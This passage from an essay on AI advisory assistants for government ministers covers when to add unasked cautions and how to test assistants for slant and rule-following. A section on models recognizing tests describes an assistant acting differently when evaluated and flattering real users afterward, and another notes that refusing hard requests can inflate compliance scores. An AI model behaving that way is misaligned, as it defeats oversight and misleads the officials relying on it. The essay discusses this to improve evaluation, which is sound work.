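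Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may grow numb to an alert they have seen before. An agency would address overload by limiting the number of cautions in a memo, and numbness by not repeating the same sentence about civilians in every memo on sanctions.

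Stronger alerts get better results. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital.

| What the software required | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a reminder) | 52,146 | 1% |
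| A revision or a written reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| A revision | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital didn't assign these levels at random. It may have used reminders for doubtful cases and compulsory revisions for obvious errors, in which case the table exaggerates the effect of a stronger alert. Still, almost nobody acted on the reminders, which suggests that a line at the bottom of a memo is unlikely to change a policy.

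A government should never require a minister to accept the assistant's correction, because that would give software a veto. Requiring a written reason for rejecting it is more defensible, but less effective than it sounds. Once the Shanghai doctors had entered a reason, the hospital stopped only 3 percent of the prescriptions. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 such prescriptions and approved 80 percent, so either most of the reasons were good or the pharmacists, who had 30 seconds for each prescription, did not check them carefully. A government could ask ministers to acknowledge in writing any expected loss of life above a threshold it has set. It should ask rarely, because otherwise staff will soon be signing on the minister's behalf.

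An increase in alerts doesn't always make people pay less attention to them. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists corrected the software's dosage rules for a children's nasal spray. Alerts about its dosage rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May. Yet the share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22 percent in March to 40 percent in May, then fell to 33 percent by December. The new alerts concerned a specific error that a doctor could fix by changing a number. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* likewise valued alerts that reminded them of things they could easily forget, and dismissed those that appeared at the wrong moment or were irrelevant to their job. A busy minister is more likely to heed "Exempting hospital fuel would lose three percentage points" than "consider the humanitarian implications".

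It is unclear how far this applies to ministers, since a doctor may see dozens of alerts in a day and a minister may see one memo. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that even in hospitals, the usual remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity, have shown promise only at single sites.

### The embargo again

The minister asked only about talks, not hospitals. A power loss at the hospitals would do grave and partly irreversible harm, and the evidence is specific, putting the chance of one at 60 percent. No earlier memo covers the hospitals, and their dependence on imported fuel isn't obvious. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the minister has overlooked them at 30 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected benefit of speaking is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, or 15 times the downside.

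So the assistant should say something. The mildest form that might work is to state the fact with its probability. But the minister may assume that the only way to protect the hospitals is to abandon the embargo, so the assistant should also offer conditional advice: "If keeping the hospitals open matters more to you than three points on the chance of talks, exempt their fuel."

The assistant shouldn't yet add that the embargo may be wrong. A minister who has read those two sentences almost certainly sees that patients' lives are at stake. If the chance that the minister has missed this is now 1 percent, the expected benefit of a caution is 0.2, which is too small to outweigh its drawbacks.

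That could change if the minister replied that the blackout is welcome because angry patients and their families will put pressure on the government. The probabilities and the expected number of deaths would stay the same, but the suffering of patients would now be the policy's method rather than a side effect. Many people who would accept it as a side effect would reject it as a method. The assistant cannot convey this difference by adding facts about fuel. If the lawyers have reviewed the embargo only as a measure against the government, the assistant should tell the minister. It should also add one sentence of caution: "Using the loss of hospital power as pressure may be wrong even if the embargo itself is justified." This is the mildest way to raise the concern, and it leaves the decision to the minister.

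### A case for silence

A finance minister asks how much a higher fuel tax would raise. While working out the answer, the assistant finds that the tax would take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. It could add that this is unfair.

The minister didn't ask about fairness. The burden is real, but parliament can reverse it in the next budget. Newspapers have argued about fairness for weeks and the opposition raised it in parliament yesterday, so the chance that the minister has overlooked the issue is perhaps 1 percent. The standard is also contested, since supporters of the tax think drivers should pay for the damage they cause. Even if the assistant generously sets B at 100, as in the embargo case, the expected benefit of raising the issue is 0.2, and it would have to exceed 0.4 to justify speaking. The assistant should give only the revenue figure.

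In this case, the assistant should stay silent only about what everybody already knows. Suppose it also notices that a drafting error in the bill would deny 200,000 pensioners the rebate that the minister promised them. Hardly anyone else is likely to have noticed the error, and the assistant would be judging the bill by the minister's own promise. It should report the error in one sentence and leave the fairness of the tax to parliament.

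## Testing an assistant and its norm

An agency can tell its assistant not to judge whether a fuel tax is fair, but to report a drafting error that would deprive pensioners of their rebate. It must then test the software to see whether the assistant follows these instructions, and run a trial with officials to see whether they judge better as a result.

### Paired requests

In the basic test of the software, the tester sends two requests in separate conversations and compares the answers. The requests contain the same evidence and differ in only one respect.

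| What differs | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Party | The governing party proposed the embargo | The opposition proposed it |
| Country | The request names the target country | It says "Country A" |
| User's apparent wish | "I have promised parliament this embargo" | "I would rather avoid this embargo" |

In the first and third pairs, both memos should put the chance of talks at 25 percent, mention the hospitals and the tankers, and treat cautions the same way. The country pair is harder to interpret, because naming a country can introduce relevant facts.

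The tester needs to run each request many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If its estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 100 runs of each request give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap.

Two memos can also match because both omit something important. If an assistant never mentions the hospitals to any minister, its memos may match but all of them will be inadequate, so the tester needs a separate list of what each memo should contain.

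### Counting both kinds of mistake

The list should also include cases where the assistant ought to say nothing. Suppose a panel reviews 200 past requests before the test and decides that 40 of them call for a caution. An assistant that never gives cautions would score 80 percent, despite missing all 40 of those cases. One that always gives them would catch all 40 but also give 160 unwarranted cautions. The agency should therefore report the rates of missed and unwarranted cautions separately, and do the same for facts the assistant volunteers.

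The panel should include people from rival parties. If they can't agree whether a request calls for a caution, testers can still use the request in a paired test, but they shouldn't count the assistant's answer as a mistake.

### Tests of political slant

The two best-known company tests compare answers to politically opposed requests. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

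On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst score was 0.138, for the o3 model. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about politics, so the figure gives a ministry limited reassurance.

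Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for one party's health policy and a matching request for the other's. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The choice of grader probably didn't decide these results, since GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92 percent of the pairs in a smaller sample. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

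The graders did differ in that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Such a grader could pass an assistant that gives one minister a full memo and the other only a polite paragraph.

Both companies tested mainly American politics, and the models are now more than a year old. Neither test would detect a shift in an estimate from 25 to 35 percent. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Among the models that did so most, the rate ranged from 31 percent for Llama 4 to 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, but this doesn't show how often a caveat was warranted. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading method to requests in different languages and also measures the difference in hedging between answers for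 and against a position. This measure is useful because hedging everything may be tiresome, but an assistant is slanted only if it hedges one side more.

### Swapping countries

Foreign policy benchmarks come closer to the minister's work. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and, in many cases, an "Actor B". Replacing these labels with real countries produced 66,473 questions, and seven models chose among two or three courses of action for each. In crises with two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the models that escalated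 most.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark on nuclear policy, found a different pattern for the United States. It put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, running every prompt five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 10 percent of the time when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear states, and 31 percent when advising North Korea. Both the questions and the models differed from those in the earlier one, so an agency shouldn't assume that a slant it finds on one subject will appear on another.

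Testing an assistant only once can be misleading, because its answers can change when the same prompt is repeated. In the repeated runs, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Sound advice may differ between countries without bias, since Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use and China's rules out striking first. When the researchers let models explain their answers on a small sample of prompts, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models handle election information, separates names from the facts behind them by replacing party names with labels such as "Party A". An agency could similarly describe the embargo's target fully without naming it, then add the name. If the estimate changes,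 the assistant is drawing on something outside the evidence, and an analyst should find out whether it is relevant knowledge or prejudice.

These benchmarks also force the models to choose an option, which an analytic assistant normally shouldn't do for a minister. In a small check on the nuclear benchmark, the models were allowed to reject the listed options. They did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation instead. A multiple-choice test would have missed this conditional advice, which may be what an agency wants most.

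Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 research records and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy, so there is little other work to draw on. They argue that good tests should reward a system for showing tradeoffs and uncertainty, because governments pursue several goals at once. By that standard, a memo that estimates the likelihood of talks with and without the hospital exemption should score higher than one that picks a policy.

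### Tests against written principles

An assistant can treat everyone alike and still ignore its rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against principles published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote prompts to probe each principle, and the researchers kept 20 per principle. The tested models answered them, and models also judged the answers. The researchers were most interested in whether a company's model follows the company's principles when judged by the company's own model, since a developer can hardly call that judge hostile.

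Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's principles 84 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's principles 64 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's principles, the paper reports 74 percent in one place and 79 percent in another. The test used Anthropic's 2023 constitution, so we can infer little from the result about the 2026 text.

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) built a more flexible test that accepts any rulebook, so an agency could use its own norm. For each rule, a model writes four requests: a direct one, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that pushes the assistant to break the rule. GPT-4o violated the firm rules in OpenAI's Model Spec on 36 percent of the requests. Two Claude models violated the firm rules in Claude's constitution on 0 and 3 percent. But the Claude models violated the Model Spec's firm rules about 19 percent of the time, so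 part of the gap exists because the Model Spec is harder to follow. On the Model Spec, the newer GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4o but worse than the Claude models.

Using a different model as judge changed one tested model's overall score by as much as 22 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the models. An agency could therefore use such a test to choose between two vendors, but a contract that requires "95 percent compliance" should name the judge model.

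Two other weaknesses matter when testing cautions. Rhodes and Singer leave refusals out of the compliance score, so an assistant can raise its score by declining the hard requests. Their software also tends to drop qualifications when it turns a document into rules. "Don't add a caution unless the harm is grave and the reader has probably overlooked it" could become "Don't add a caution", and the test would penalize the assistant for cautions that the norm allows.

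Sometimes the norm is at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges check a large set of answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. The answers responded to requests that set two values against each other. Any two judges agreed on about 70 percent of the answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed largely because they interpreted the rules differently. If an agency's reviewers can't agree whether a memo breaks its norm, the agency should rewrite the norm before blaming the assistant.

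### Models that recognize a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

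A clean result is harder to trust when a model can tell it is being tested, even though it may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Pairing the requests doesn't help with this, because a model that recognizes both as tests can give the eager minister and the hesitant one identical memos and still flatter real ministers later.

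Evaluators can check whether tests seem realistic by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during ordinary work, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for a language model called Beam. If an assistant mentions being tested in 30 percent of test memos and 1 percent of real ones, the tests look artificial. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the tests are realistic, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

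Tests are better when they are made from real work. To check how realistic its scenarios were, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's own staff working with an AI coding tool. An agency could take last month's requests, including attachments and typing errors, and change only what the minister appears to want. It should also keep auditing real memos, because only those certainly weren't written for a test.

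### A trial on analysts

Even an assistant that follows its norm perfectly may have a bad norm. To find out, an agency can assign analysts at random to three groups. Everyone gets the same folder of evidence, which includes a report on the hospitals' generators, and a memo in one of three forms:

| Group | What the memo contains |
|---|---|
| Description only | The chance of talks and the facts about the fuel trade |
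| Value-relevant facts | The same, plus "Hospitals have a 60 percent chance of losing power" |
| Normative caution | All of the above, plus "It may be wrong to risk patients' lives for a one-in-four chance of talks" |

The third memo keeps the sentence about hospitals, so any difference between the second and third groups comes from the caution. The trial would run in this order:

1. A week beforehand, the analysts rank what matters to them in such decisions, among other questions that disguise the purpose.
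2. After reading, they list every consequence they would raise with the minister. This has to come before any question about hospitals, which would give the answer away.
3. They estimate several probabilities, including the chance of a long blackout.
4. They choose between imposing the embargo, exempting hospital fuel, dropping the plan and asking for more information.

The lists show which harms the analysts noticed. People who don't know which memo each analyst read should score the lists. The estimates are used to calculate each analyst's Brier score and to check whether readers of the same memo make the same errors. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.3, ten advisers are equivalent to 2.7 independent opinions instead of 5.3.

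The choices have no correct answer, but the agency can compare them with the analysts' earlier rankings. If analysts who put patients first exempt the fuel more often after reading the factual sentence, the memo has helped them act on their own priorities. If the caution also leads analysts who put talks first to exempt the fuel more often, it may have changed what they value.

Real events are a poor basis for the Brier scores because a worse estimate can score better by luck. If the caution pushed readers from a correct estimate of 30 percent to 45 percent, luck alone would typically shift the difference between the groups' scores by about 0.04 over ten events, and recruiting more readers wouldn't reduce that shift. A simulation avoids this problem. If a simulated country's hospitals lose power for over a week in 300 of 1,000 runs, the designers know the chance is 30 percent and can calculate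 each reader's expected score.

### How many people

Suppose people's average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the agency wants to detect a difference of 0.02 between two groups. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.02² ≈ 390

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). Three groups need about 1,170 people in total, which is also enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of readers who notice the hospitals. The agency should first measure the standard deviation in a small pilot, because if it is 0.20, the trial needs four times as many people.

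A Brier score difference of 0.02 is fairly large, corresponding to a shift of about 14 percentage points in the estimates of readers who would otherwise be well calibrated. A 5-point shift raises the score by only 0.0025, and detecting that difference would take about 25,000 people per group. Comparing the estimates directly would take only about 250 per group if their standard deviation is 20 points. The agency should make this comparison separately for supporters and opponents of embargoes, because a caution could push them in opposite directions.

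Asking each person for more forecasts is cheaper than recruiting more people, but each extra forecast adds less information than one from a new person, because someone who is careless or gloomy on one question tends to be so on the next. Jensen and colleagues faced the same problem with models, and counted each nuclear scenario once regardless of how many answers it had produced. Suppose the 390 people made ten forecasts each, and any two scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. Each person's ten forecasts would then provide only as much information as 2.7 forecasts from different people. With twenty forecasts each, about 355 people would provide the same information as the original 390, and no number of forecasts per person would reduce the number of people needed below about 320.

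Few agencies can spare 1,170 analysts. An agency with fewer could give each analyst all three kinds of memo, on different cases, and compare that analyst's forecasts across the three kinds. On the same assumptions, and if a caution affects everyone equally, a study of about 75 people making ten forecasts with each kind of memo could detect the difference of 0.02. But someone who has just read a caution may look for moral problems in the next memo too, which would make description alone seem more effective than it is. The agency could also recruit students, though they may be easier to sway than officials.

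### When to change the norm

The agency should decide what each result would mean before it sees any of them. Otherwise, people who like cautions will find reasons to keep them, and people who dislike them will find reasons not to. It could start with these rules:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Readers given the facts notice more harms than readers given description only, and their estimates are no worse | Require value-relevant facts |
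| The caution makes Brier scores worse by 0.02 or more, and readers notice no more harms than with the facts alone | Stop unasked cautions |
| The caution helps readers notice more harms, and their estimates are no worse | Allow cautions about grave harms |
| The caution helps readers notice more harms but makes their estimates worse | Show it only after readers have recorded their estimates, and test again |
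| Readers' errors become more alike | Collect first estimates before anyone sees the memo |
| Paired requests reveal a slant | Repair or replace the assistant, and leave the norm alone |

The claim that the caution group does no worse also needs evidence. With 390 people per group, the margin of error on a difference in Brier scores is about 0.014. If the caution group scores 0.003 worse, the agency can rule out harm as large as 0.02. If it scores 0.008 worse, the true difference could be as high as 0.022, so the agency can't call the caution harmless just because the difference isn't statistically significant.

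A change in readers' choices shouldn't decide the matter alone. If the caution leads more readers to exempt hospital fuel, even though they noticed no new harm and gave the same estimates, it has probably changed how much weight they give to patients. Some officials would call that an improvement, and others would call it manipulation. The trial can measure the change, but an accountable official has to decide whether the agency's software should cause it.

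The agency should repeat the paired requests whenever the vendor updates the model. It needs to repeat the trial on people only if the form of the memos or the kind of reader changes.
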